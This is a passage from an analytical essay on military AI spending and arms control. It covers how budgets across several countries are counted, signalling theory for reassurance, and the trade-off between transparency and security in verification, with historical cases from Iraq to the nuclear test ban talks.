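The United States is more open about its goals. The Department of War wants to become an "AI-first" organisation and "win the AI arms race". In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on rapid AI adoption across the government, and three days later a memorandum gave the national security agencies similar instructions (Lackey, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*). A new Pentagon AI strategy adds "Pace Setting Projects", with $500 million in the one-time request for uses such as cyber operations, intelligence reporting and equipment maintenance. Directive 3000.09 still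 sets the public rules for reviewing autonomous weapons. A rival can learn from this that the United States wants to lead and move fast, but not which decisions its commanders would hand to AI in a war.

### China, Russia and France

China's announced defence budget has recently grown by about 7 per cent a year, reaching about 1.78 trillion yuan, or roughly $245 billion, in 2025. The government has traditionally divided the total into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment, with no line for AI. Outside analysts believe the total omits some military research, weapons bought abroad and paramilitary forces. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put Chinese military spending in 2024 at about $314 billion, roughly a third above the official budget. The Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military put it at 40 to 90 per cent above the official budget, or about $330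 billion to $450 billion, a range wide enough that even a very large AI programme could go unnoticed.

China's public statements on military AI deal with principles. The foreign ministry's 2021 position paper calls on countries, and major powers in particular, to avoid seeking absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapons under human control. The arms control white paper of November 2025 also treats military AI as a matter of rules and restraint. Neither document contains a budget or a list of programmes. China's military ambitions are easier to find in its 2019 defence white paper, which described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon. The American documents express a wish for dominance that the Chinese ones reject, but this difference in language reveals little about what either country is buying.

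Chinese military units and state-owned arms makers publish some of their tenders and contract awards, which researchers have used to study military AI spending. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined more than 66,000 purchase records from 2020 and found 343 contracts related to AI. It estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems. A later study from the same centre examined 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024 and found that many of the winners came from outside the traditional state arms industry. Such notices are good evidence of what particular units want, but weaker evidence of total spending because they exclude secret contracts.

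Russia discloses even less. It planned to spend about 13.5 trillion roubles on national defence in 2025, but it keeps close to a third of federal spending secret and publishes no total for military AI. Its defence ministry announced a department for AI weapons in 2022. The drones Russia flies over Ukraine are probably a better guide to its abilities than its budget.

France is unusual in publishing a specific figure. In 2024 its armed forces ministry set up a defence AI agency with about €300 million a year, and it planned to spend about €2 billion on AI between 2024 and 2030. The whole military plan for those years is €413 billion, so AI would take about 0.5% of it. AI software inside a new French aircraft or missile may well be counted in that weapon's budget instead.

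### How outsiders arrive at a total

An analyst who wants a figure for a country with a published budget has to build it up in stages:

1. Choose a definition of AI and turn it into search terms. No definition has general agreement, so two competent analysts may start with different lists.
2. Search the budget documents. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, reports a search for "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated". It found the $13.4 billion scattered over 348 lines, 62 of them for buying equipment.
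3. Decide how much of each line to count. The 2027 request includes $2.58 billion for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. The software that flies the jet is AI, and the landing gear is not, but they share a budget.
4. Remove anything counted twice.
5. Estimate what the documents hide, such as classified work.

Double counting can produce very large errors. The Pentagon's "Drone Dominance" programme costs $53.6 billion, and its separate heading for autonomous and remotely operated systems comes to $54.0 billion. The two overlap but cover different spending. They share $39.2 billion, and Drone Dominance also includes $14.4 billion for shooting down hostile drones. The combined total is therefore $68.4 billion, but simply adding the two figures would give $107.6 billion. An unnamed Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion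 covered "all unmanned efforts", yet the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists a further $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems.

A search also misses purchases that don't have their own budget line. A White House request for emergency funds in June 2026 included $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy" with no further breakdown. Lackey explains that headquarters usually pay for AI planning software from operations and maintenance accounts, where it competes with training and repairs for money. He wants Congress to create a dedicated line for this software, and he discloses that he works for a company that sells it. A dedicated line would also make American spending easier for other countries to understand.

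Honest totals for the AI Arsenal can differ widely. The Pentagon reports $46.0 billion. The Congressional Research Service reports $29.5 billion, probably because it counts purchases and research but leaves out operations, construction and classified funds. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports $4.2 billion, based on a document that covers only purchases. A foreign official who read only one of these figures could misjudge the total by a factor of eleven.

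Private investment is even harder to classify as military or civilian. The Pentagon supplies its staff with commercial AI models through a platform called GenAI.mil, and the fees for those models are military spending. The far larger cost of developing them falls mainly on the companies and their investors. An analyst can defend counting any share of that cost between none and all. Leaving it out makes a country with a strong AI industry look weaker than it is, but including all of it counts spending on civilian uses, such as helping schoolchildren with homework, as military.

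### One drone programme, three totals

Drone Dominance is a convenient test of counting rules because the Department of War publishes its parts:

| Part of Drone Dominance | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Software and controls that let drones work together | 4.50 |
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.85 |
| Defences against enemy drones | 14.40 |
| Supply sites, containers and transport | 13.53 |
| Operators, exercises and upkeep | 4.32 |
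| Total | 53.60 |

The AI share of the defence request depends on the definition of AI spending. Counting only software gives $4.5 billion, or 0.3 per cent of the whole request. Including the machines that carry the software gives $21.35 billion, or 1.5 per cent. Counting every programme that depends on autonomy gives $53.6 billion, or 3.7 per cent.

Each counting rule has a flaw. Counting only software leaves out the aircraft a swarm needs. Adding the machines includes some that a person may steer for the whole flight. The full total includes leased warehouses, though an army that can't supply its drones can't use many of them.

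Suppose two rivals run identical programmes, and each counts only the software in its own but everything in the other's. Each would believe the other was outspending it twelve to one. In the arms race equations, that would be an overestimate (*w*) of about 12, even though neither had hidden any spending. The two governments could correct the mistake by exchanging a five-row table of their spending.

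### Is this an arms race?

Scharre (2021) argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that military AI competition is not an arms race, although writers on the subject often call it one. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two or more comparable rivals increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of pressure from one another. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation and arms-race growth at more than 10 per cent.

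Scharre thought military AI spending was far too small to count as an arms race. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon's fiscal 2020 budget included about $5 billion for AI-related research and development, or 0.7 per cent of a total of more than $700 billion. He added that most private investment in AI has nothing to do with arms.

The 2027 request looks very different, but only if the one-time money is included:

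| Measure | Billions of dollars | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development, 2020 | 5 | 0.7% |
| AI and command networks, full 2027 request | 58.5 | 4.0% |
| The same, plus autonomous and remotely operated systems | 112.5 | 7.8% |
| AI and command networks, annual 2027 money only | 9.6 to 12.5 | 0.9 to 1.1% |

The last row is a range because the Pentagon does not make clear whether the $58.5 billion includes two smaller one-time items totaling $2.9 billion. The 2020 estimate also used a narrower definition than the later figures. Even so, if Congress refuses the one-time money and doesn't replace it, the American share will be only a little above the share Scharre considered negligible.

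Wallace's test concerns growth, however, so a small share matters mainly because small programmes can't raise the total much. According to the Department of War, the defence budget rose 17 per cent before adjusting for inflation, from $861.9 billion in 2025 to $1,009.1 billion in 2026. The 2027 request would have raised it by another 44 per cent, and the United States would easily have passed Wallace's threshold if Congress had agreed. The AI Arsenal and Drone Dominance together made up $99.6 billion of that requested increase, or nearly a quarter.

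Congress seems unlikely to agree. A total near $1 trillion would mean almost no growth in 2027. Much of the increase in 2026 came from one-time funding in an earlier law, and the Senate Appropriations Committee notes in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had committed only half of that money almost a year after the law passed. China's official budget has grown by about 7 per cent a year, and Wallace's definition requires unusual growth on both sides. On the figures likely to become law, Scharre's conclusion still holds, though more narrowly than in 2021, and it relies on incomplete figures for China.

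Total military spending is arguably the wrong measure. Britain and Germany are the standard example of an arms race because they competed in battleships, and a similar race in drones could begin well before it noticeably raised any country's total spending. The American request for autonomous systems quadrupled in one year. Without one-time money, it would have grown from $13.4 billion to $14.8 billion, or about 10 per cent before inflation, and the 2026 figure may also include some one-time money. There is no comparable Chinese series, so we can't use spending on autonomous systems to test whether the two countries are in an arms race.

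Scharre prefers the label "security dilemma" to "arms race", and worries that militaries will put systems into service before testing them properly if they believe they are in a race. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Scharre also accepts that countries could enter something like a race for speed, with each handing more decisions to machines to keep up with the other. This could happen even on quite a small budget.

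### What a comparable declaration would need

Two governments could exchange totals for "military AI" tomorrow and learn almost nothing. For the numbers to be comparable, each declaration would need at least the following:

- Separate lines for software, the vehicles and weapons that carry it, computing infrastructure, and staff. Each side could then recalculate the other's total under its own rule.
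- A common way to treat AI inside larger programmes. Governments might count the full cost of any weapon that can choose targets by itself, for example, and only the software contract for other equipment.
- The stage that the money has reached. A request, an approved budget and actual spending can differ by tens of billions of dollars, and funds meant to last several years need dividing between them.
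- All the accounts involved, including the operating budgets that pay for software subscriptions.
- Money from outside the defence ministry, such as state investment funds that own shares in companies with military contracts.
- A breakdown by purpose, since some uses alarm a rival far more than others.
- Figures in national currency with an agreed method of conversion, since a given sum in dollars hires more engineers in China than in the United States.
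- Several past years on the same basis, because a single year can't show whether spending is speeding up.

Some states already report their military spending to the United Nations, and those reports could include such a table as an annex. The United States could fill in perhaps half of it from public documents, while China could fill in almost none of it that way. Chinese experts also have their own arguments about which side gains from openness.

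Classified programmes are harder to disclose, but a state could report their combined cost as a single sum without naming them. The United States already does this with intelligence, publishing the total budget each year and keeping nearly all the details secret.

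## What makes a disclosure believable

Suppose China reported that its armed forces had spent $3 billion on AI last year. American analysts would ask whether China would have reported the same figure if it had really spent $30 billion. If so, the report should hardly change their minds, even if it were true.

A statement of this kind is cheap talk, meaning that a hostile state can make it as easily as a peaceful one. A costly signal is an act that a peaceful state would accept but a hostile one would lose too much by imitating. Despite the name, an honest state may lose nothing by sending one. For example, a country gives up very little by letting foreigners inspect an empty warehouse. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that what matters is how much a dishonest state would lose by doing the same thing.

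### How far a rival should change its mind

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is hostile, and the rival declares that its military AI is purely defensive. Perhaps 90 per cent of peaceful states would say this, but so would 80 per cent of hostile states, because they give up nothing by saying it. Out of 100 peaceful and 100 hostile states, 90 and 80 would make the statement, so the chance that a state making it is hostile is 80 out of 170, or about 47 per cent.

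Now suppose the rival lets foreign officers watch it test a drone swarm, and that 90 per cent of peaceful states but only 20 per cent of hostile ones would do this. The chance of hostility falls to 20 out of 110, or about 18 per cent.

| | Chance the rival is hostile if it does this | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Statement (90% of peaceful states, 80% of hostile) | 47% | 67% |
| Act (90% of peaceful states, 20% of hostile) | 18% | 89% |

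When a statement is easy to make, other governments learn much more about a government's intentions if it refuses to make the statement than if it agrees. Even a hostile government therefore has a reason to join pledges of human control over AI in war.

Repeating a statement that is easy to make doesn't make it much more believable. If each repetition were fresh evidence, 13 statements would be as convincing as one act that requires a sacrifice, but a state that has lied once can easily repeat the lie. Starting beliefs also matter. A government that was 90 per cent sure of its rival's hostility would still be 67 per cent sure after watching the drone test.

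These percentages are invented, and a real government would have to guess the actual ones. Analysts who agree about what a rival did can still disagree about whether a hostile state would have done it.

### Kydd's account of reassurance

The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out when peaceful states can use costly signals to recognise each other. His central result, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), is that they can do so if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out his model as a game with the following payoffs:

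| Outcome | Value to a peaceful state | Value to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits a rival that cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both compete | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the rival exploits it | −1 | −1 |

Both kinds of state suffer equally from being exploited. They differ only in that a hostile state would rather exploit a trusting rival than cooperate with it.

The two states play twice, and each sees the other's first move before making its second. Let *s* be the size of the first round's stakes compared with the second's, and *t* the chance that the rival is peaceful. A hostile state can bluff by cooperating in the first round. This lowers its first-round payoff by *s* whatever the rival does, because it gets *s* instead of 2*s* if the rival cooperates, and −*s* instead of 0 if the rival doesn't. If the rival is peaceful, the bluff wins its trust, and the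 hostile state can exploit it in the second round for a payoff of 2. On average, bluffing therefore leaves the hostile state worse off when *s* is greater than 2*t*.

A peaceful state that cooperates first gains *s* if the rival is also peaceful and loses *s* if it is hostile. With a peaceful rival, it also gets 2 from cooperation in the second round. It will take the risk when *ts* + 2*t* is greater than (1 − *t*)*s*. Together, the two conditions give a range of first steps that only peaceful states would take:

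| Chance the rival is peaceful | Smallest first step that works | Largest first step that works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Hostile states will imitate a disclosure that is too small, and peaceful states are too frightened to make one that is too large. For military AI, publishing a page of principles is probably too small a step, and handing over missile guidance software is too large. Letting a rival watch a test might fall in between.

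There is always some range of first steps that works, so Kydd concluded that peaceful states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", provided they start small enough. But the range becomes very narrow. At one chance in ten, the first step must be worth between 20 and 25 per cent of the second, and no defence ministry can measure the stakes of a disclosure that precisely.

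Kydd's historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops without waiting for the West to do the same. A leader planning to invade Western Europe would have greatly hurt his own chances by doing this.

Offensive realists doubt that suitable signals are often available. They think that if a gesture is safe enough for a frightened state to make, a hostile state can usually fake it safely too. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played the game for about a dollar a round. The computer assigned each player a "peaceful" or "hostile" role by setting the payoffs, and gave the odds that the other player was peaceful.

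The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, peaceful players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves, so cooperating was weak evidence that a player was peaceful. When the first round was worth twice the second, they made nearly 85 per cent. Pairs of peaceful players did best at middling stakes. But when each player had only a one-in-three chance of being peaceful, 60 to 80 per cent of these pairs failed to cooperate in the second round even at middling stakes, although the theory predicted that they would nearly always succeed at some of those stakes.

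Governments probably face a harder problem than the students did, because nobody tells them the odds or the payoffs. But they have more than two rounds and can take small steps over years.

### Why promises of restraint are weak

Yoder argues that it is harder to convince a rival of peaceful aims than of a willingness to fight. A public threat is believable because a leader who backs down looks weak at home. A leader who breaks a promise of restraint may face no such backlash, since voters often prefer toughness. Experiments have found that the public punishes broken assurances less than broken threats, or doesn't punish them at all. A president who publicly promised to limit autonomous weapons could probably drop the limit without losing many votes.

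Countries that are growing stronger have more trouble being believed, because a hostile state also has good reason to behave well while it is weak, so that others leave it alone until it is strong. Yoder writes that China cooperated with many American-led institutions in the early 2000s, but American observers knew that a China with hostile plans might have done the same. Military AI could make this worse if a country can gain or lose a lead within a year or two, because a promise from a state that is behind is poor evidence of what it will do once it is ahead.

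### What makes a false report expensive

Legislatures and a free press can make a government credible even when it makes no special effort to be believed. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, point out that a hostile policy takes many people to plan and carry out, any of whom may reveal it. A government can watch its staff and restrict what they tell one another, but this makes the policy less effective. When concealment is difficult, the absence of any sign of a hostile policy is evidence of peaceful aims.

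Suppose a secret programme for a surprise attack would have a 60 per cent chance of leaking in an open country and a 10 per cent chance in a closed one. If nothing leaks, an observer who initially put the chance of hostility at 50 per cent should lower it to 29 per cent for the open country, but only to 47 per cent for the closed one. Openness is likely to provide less reassurance about AI than about ships, because a few dozen engineers can retrain a model, while building a battleship takes a shipyard full of workers.

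Regular reports are more believable if outsiders can compare them with other evidence. The American defence budget leaves out spending on nuclear weapons, which the Department of Energy pays for. According to The Cipher Brief, outsiders can correct for this fairly easily because the rest of the government's accounts are open, while China's reluctance to publish details raises suspicion. A government can easily invent a total for one year, but ten years of invented totals would have to agree with one another and with contract notices, chip imports and satellite photographs of data centres. A government that has published a longer series also has more to lose if someone finds a false entry.

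Agreeing to outside inspection can itself be informative, because a state is likely to agree only if it is confident of passing or of hiding the evidence. How much the agreement reveals depends on what inspectors could find. They could count the processors in a building, but the owner could move a forbidden model to another building in minutes. Peaceful states may also refuse inspection to protect military secrets, so a refusal is weaker evidence of hostility than the 89 per cent in the example above implies.

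Visible spending on testing is a different kind of costly signal. Competition tempts militaries to cut testing short, so a state that openly spends two years on trials accepts a delay that would be hard for a state in a hurry. However, aggressors also want weapons that work, and one that plans to attack in ten years has plenty of time for trials. Testing is therefore better evidence that a state isn't rushing than that it is peaceful.

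### When openness adds noise

An open society also produces a lot of misleading information. Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord studied seven crises from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. Neither side wanted war in any of them, but four ended in war. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, they found that openness often made the crisis worse. The effect of openness on the First World War was unclear, and in one case a lack of openness seemed to help ease tensions.

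Before the war of June 1967, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could follow Israeli politics in the press. Newspapers gave the most space to the most belligerent Israeli leaders, but also reported that the country was divided about how to respond to the crisis. Nasser concluded that he could safely prolong it for political gain. Finel and Lord argue that he had so much material that he could find support for whatever he already believed.

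Britain and France had a similar problem in 1898, when they quarrelled over territory on the Upper Nile. Both had free presses, which reported unauthorised views and played down conciliatory ones. Officials ignored much of this coverage and kept up secret exchanges, but Finel and Lord think the crisis might never have happened without the publicity. The two countries avoided war only because France accepted a humiliating defeat.

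Finel and Lord studied only crises, so they could not count the crises that openness had prevented, and they accept that openness may be good on balance. Their finding is also consistent with Yoder and Spaniel's argument. A rival can learn something from seeing no sign of a hostile programme over several years, but in a crisis it may have two days to decide which of 50 contradictory statements represents government policy.

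Public accounts of military AI spending have already contained some noise of this kind. In December 2015 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the next budget would probably contain $12 billion to $15 billion for wargames, experiments and demonstrations to test ideas about AI and autonomy. *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017) described the money as a request for "AI and autonomous weaponry". A foreign analyst who read only the later description would have thought the Pentagon was buying weapons when it was planning experiments.

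### Revealing to deter

The same speech, published as *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, is unusually frank about why a government might disclose some of its AI work and hide the rest. Work was explaining the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to use new technology, above all AI and autonomy, to make up for the growing strength of Russia and China. He said the United States would "reveal to deter and conceal for warfighting advantage", and added, "I want our competitors to wonder what's behind the black curtain."

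A month earlier, Breaking Defense's *We'll Unveil Third Offset Details In FY17 Budget, Except The Black Part* (2015) reported his warning that the budget would show only some of the Pentagon's technological bets. He recalled that the Pentagon did not discuss stealth aircraft until 1989, although they were central to its plans in the 1970s and 1980s.

Work's example of a successful disclosure was Assault Breaker, a 1977 demonstration of precision weapons. According to Work, the Soviets held a large exercise based on what they thought the technology could do, and the results alarmed them. Within five years, the head of their general staff had concluded that such weapons could stop a Soviet attack as effectively as battlefield nuclear weapons. Work believes this helped end the Cold War, but that claim is hard to test.

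In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long examine the choice governments face when a weapon depends on secrecy. Revealing the weapon may deter a rival, but it may also help the rival find a countermeasure. Green and Long argue that long peacetime competitions can make revealing such weapons worthwhile, although many scholars had concluded that states would rarely do so. States are more likely to reveal a capability when it can be duplicated and when they doubt that the rival could counter it. Their main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War.

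States rarely have to choose between disclosing everything and disclosing nothing. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests that a navy could prove it can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding how the missile and its sensors work. He also notes that crews may use a weapon badly if total secrecy keeps them from ever practising with it under realistic conditions.

States can also reveal capabilities to make a rival waste money. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes disclosures that lead competitors to spend on defences against something they only partly understand. War on the Rocks cites the unveiling of two American stealth aircraft, the B-2 and the F-117, as a successful use of selective disclosure against the Soviet Union. A government using disclosure this way wants its rival to overestimate it, which means it is trying to raise *w* in the arms race equations.

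Selective disclosure makes sincere disclosure harder to believe. A rival that knows a state hides some of its programmes will assume that a published list of AI programmes leaves out the most important ones. The rival can still learn something by considering which way the state would want to mislead it. A state trying to frighten others has good reason to exaggerate, as Khrushchev did about his missiles, so its admission that a system performs badly deserves some weight. The same admission is worth much less from a state that wants to look harmless. Since most governments want to frighten some audiences and calm others, an outsider often cannot tell which motive lies behind a disclosure.

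### Intentions or capabilities first?

Chinese and American officials have argued for years about what a state should disclose first. In 2009 a Chinese official called openness about strategic intentions "the most basic and important" kind (Kardon 2010, *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency*). When foreigners ask how many nuclear weapons China has, Chinese officials tend to point to the country's published doctrine.

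One reason is that openness about capabilities favours the stronger side. An article in Beijing Review (2012) argued that a strong country deters others by showing its forces, while a weak one becomes more vulnerable. The argument has force where the weaker side's safety depends on its rival's uncertainty. The United States might hope to destroy China's long-range missiles in a first strike and shoot down any that survived, if China had only a few and the United States knew where they all were. The Strategist cites the analyst Gregory Kulacki, who blames American missile defences for China's refusal to discuss the size of its nuclear force.

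The argument also implies that China should become more open as it grows stronger, and Kardon saw some signs of this in 2010. China had shown 52 new weapons systems in a parade the previous October, which its defence ministry called an important step towards transparency. The parade showed what the weapons looked like, but Kardon noted that foreign experts doubted whether the Chinese military could use them effectively in combat. He expected China to become more open over time as its forces improved, but this has not happened for military AI.

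The usual American reply is that nobody can check a government's intentions and that they can change. Work said the Pentagon planned against potential adversaries' capabilities, "not necessarily intentions", and that China's actions would be the true test of its talk of a peaceful rise. Kardon adds that outsiders need facts about a country's capabilities to judge whether its stated aims are true.

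The United States has tried disclosing its intentions, without much success. In April 2014 the Obama administration briefed Chinese military leaders on its emerging doctrine for cyber operations, expecting a similar briefing in return, but did not get one. The Council on Foreign Relations observed that Chinese planners, like American ones, would give more weight to capabilities than to stated intentions. It also noted that the admiral heading US Strategic Command had spoken of America's ability to deny others the use of cyberspace, which was unlikely to reassure China.

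A second Chinese argument is that transparency results from trust, so the two countries should build trust first. The Diplomat's *Military Transparency Is Overrated* (2014) attributes this view to some Chinese scholars, and Xiao wrote in 2025 that rebuilding basic trust was the only viable way forward on military AI. Kydd's theory suggests the reverse, that small costly steps create trust. The experiment by Yoder and Haynes gives each side some support. Costly steps built trust, but players who began with little trust were less willing to take them.

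A stated intention is most useful alongside a fact about capabilities that could contradict it. For example, a navy that says its undersea drones are for coastal defence could also disclose that they travel no more than 100 kilometres from port. If the size of the battery sets that limit, a rival can estimate the drones' range from photographs and watch for a larger model. A limit set by software gives the rival little more than a promise, because the navy can remove it overnight.

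## Why proof of restraint can expose military secrets

A navy that uses software to limit the range of its drones can prove the limit only by letting a rival examine the software, which might also show the rival how to jam the drones. This is an example of the transparency-security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance may also reveal weaknesses a rival can exploit.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is this trade-off between proving restraint and protecting military secrets. States almost never let inspectors go anywhere at any time, even though doing so would remove the fear of cheating that is more commonly blamed for the lack of agreements.

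### How the model works

Coe and Vaynman imagine two states in a dispute. B could develop new weapons, and A would like to stop it. (The results are similar if both can arm.) Whatever they are arguing about is worth 1 in each period, and they bargain over how to divide it. A period goes like this:

1. A either acts against B or offers it a share. Acting could mean an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of A's own, and it ends the game.
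2. B opens itself to monitoring or stays closed. It then accepts or rejects the offer, and rejecting it also leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it can secretly pay for an attempt to develop weapons. The attempt may fail, but B can try again in the next period.
4. If the attempt succeeds, A finds out. If it fails, A may still detect it, and has a better chance of doing so if B is open.

Monitoring can mean inspections, flights over B's territory or B's own reports. It helps A catch B cheating, but A may also learn where B's forces are weak, or which of B's officers might join a coup. Both could then expect A to do better against B in a conflict.

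A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, A must be likely enough to detect cheating that B would rather not cheat. Under the security requirement, A must not learn so much that it would rather attack or outbuild B than keep the deal.

Without a deal, B always stays closed because openness would help A in a conflict. The appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* proves that A already expects B to arm in that case, so B's motive is not to hide a weapons programme. A government can thus refuse inspection for reasons unrelated to what the inspectors are looking for.

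### When a state can monitor from outside

If A's own spies and satellites can see enough, a deal needs no monitoring help from B. Such a deal can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The symbols mean:

- **δ**: how much a gain in the next period is worth compared with the same gain now.
- **λ**: the chance that one attempt to arm succeeds.
- **τ**: the chance that A detects an attempt in the period when B makes it.
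- **S**: the surplus, or what the two states together save by having a deal.
- **k**: what an attempt costs B.
- **W**: what B can expect from then on if it gets the new weapons.
- **V**: what B can expect if the deal collapses before it gets them.

The left side is what B risks losing if it cheats, and the right side is what it stands to gain. A finds out about an attempt if it succeeds (λ), or if it fails but A detects it (τ(1 − λ)). A then stops rewarding B for its restraint, and S is the largest reward A could have given.

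If δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, S = 5, k = 1 and W − V = 20, B's expected gain from an attempt is −1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 20, or 0.9. Its expected loss is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 5, or 0.475 + 4.275τ. The loss equals the gain when τ is just under 0.10, so A needs at least about a 10 per cent chance of detecting an attempt in each period.

That is surprisingly low, especially since the prize for successful cheating is as large as the model allows. With δ at 0.95, everything in dispute is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 20 over the whole future, so a difference of 20 between W and V means that the weapons would take B from nothing to everything. If B kept trying until it succeeded or got caught, it would succeed slightly more than half the time. But this would take about five periods on average, and B would have to pay for every attempt and risk a reward that was otherwise safe.

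If W − V were 15, the deal would hold even if A could not detect B's work on the weapons, because A would learn about them once B had them and could end the deal then. If instead B's chance of success doubled to 20 per cent and nothing else changed, A would need a 49 per cent chance of detection. This makes limits on AI harder to sustain, since a state can retrain a model much faster than it can build a warship.

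### How openness can make a state less safe

Suppose A's own intelligence detects almost nothing, so B has to open up. The original condition still applies, with a higher τ and with W and V unchanged in this example, and the deal must also satisfy

1 + δZ − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Z is what A could expect from a conflict after seeing inside B. The left side combines this with what B could expect if it threw the inspectors out and armed. If the total is more than the two states have to share, no division can satisfy both. With the numbers above, Z cannot be higher than about 19.

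Useful intelligence also shrinks S. Suppose that in a conflict A could expect 15 and B nothing, which leaves the surplus of 5. As inspections improve A's prospects, A needs a larger share to stay peaceful, and less remains to reward B:

| What A could expect from a conflict after inspections (Z) | Most that B can get from a deal | Chance of detection the deal needs |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (A learned nothing useful) | 5 | 10% |
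| 17 | 3 | 24% |
| 18 | 2 | 42% |
| 19 | 1 | 94% |
| 19.5 | 0.5 | No level is enough |

If B accepted inspections that gave A a 20 per cent chance of detecting cheating but raised A's prospects from 15 to 18 per cent, the deal would fail. If inspections gave A no advantage, Coe and Vaynman prove that some deal would always be possible, however much B wanted to cheat. Their proof assumes that each side knows what the other has to gain and lose, but in practice A may not realise how dangerous its inspections look to B.

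### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq is the clearest example of that misunderstanding. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors searched the country for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, planning to restart them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, point out that the United States was helping Saddam Hussein's opponents plot against him and that the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Iraq obstructed inspections almost entirely at sites tied to Saddam's security, but senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

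Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off, but it is hard to be sure. Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected, and a US government that wanted to overthrow Saddam might not have accepted a clean report.

Between the world wars, the great powers signed treaties in Washington and London that limited large warships without inspections. The ships took years to build in places where spies could see them. The British Admiralty had misread German shipbuilding in 1909 but had noticed the early orders. Armies and air forces were harder to limit because a country with conscription could expand its army quickly and aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers. Allied inspectors had supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought this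 had worked.

But Britain would not accept such inspections itself. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only because other countries did not know. Britain had also promised to protect France from a German attack, and it worried that the French might stop believing the promise if they saw how small its stocks were.

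By 1951, the CIA had noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more about the United States. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later. Coe and Vaynman credit that success to better satellites, which let each side count missile silos without entering the other's territory.

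Satellites were less useful for monitoring the medium-range missiles that the superpowers discussed in the 1980s, because these moved on vehicles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories, including those working on stealth technology. Negotiators later found a narrower method, in which inspectors would watch one production plant and a sensor would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals' secrecy protected incompetence more than military strength. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987.

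According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off arose in all three settings, but this doesn't show how much of the spending it caused.

### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to TIME's *world test ban chronology*, the Soviet Union proposed three visits a year in 1960, while the United States suggested 20. The next year, the Soviet Union withdrew the offer and said that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

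By early 1963 the West had reduced its request to seven inspections, and Khrushchev was again offering three. A misunderstanding had made matters worse, because the Soviets thought the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections, while Dean said he had offered eight to ten. The U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the two conversations were informal and had no interpreter. In July Khrushchev withdrew the offer, and the treaty the three countries signed in August did not cover underground tests.

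Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, observes that both proposed numbers of inspections were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not technical findings by seismologists. The trade-off between verification and secrecy explains why Moscow wanted a limit, since Khrushchev said that more than three inspections would amount to spying. It explains less well why the limit had to be three, because a fourth inspection was unlikely to expose secrets that the first three would not.

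### Where military AI falls

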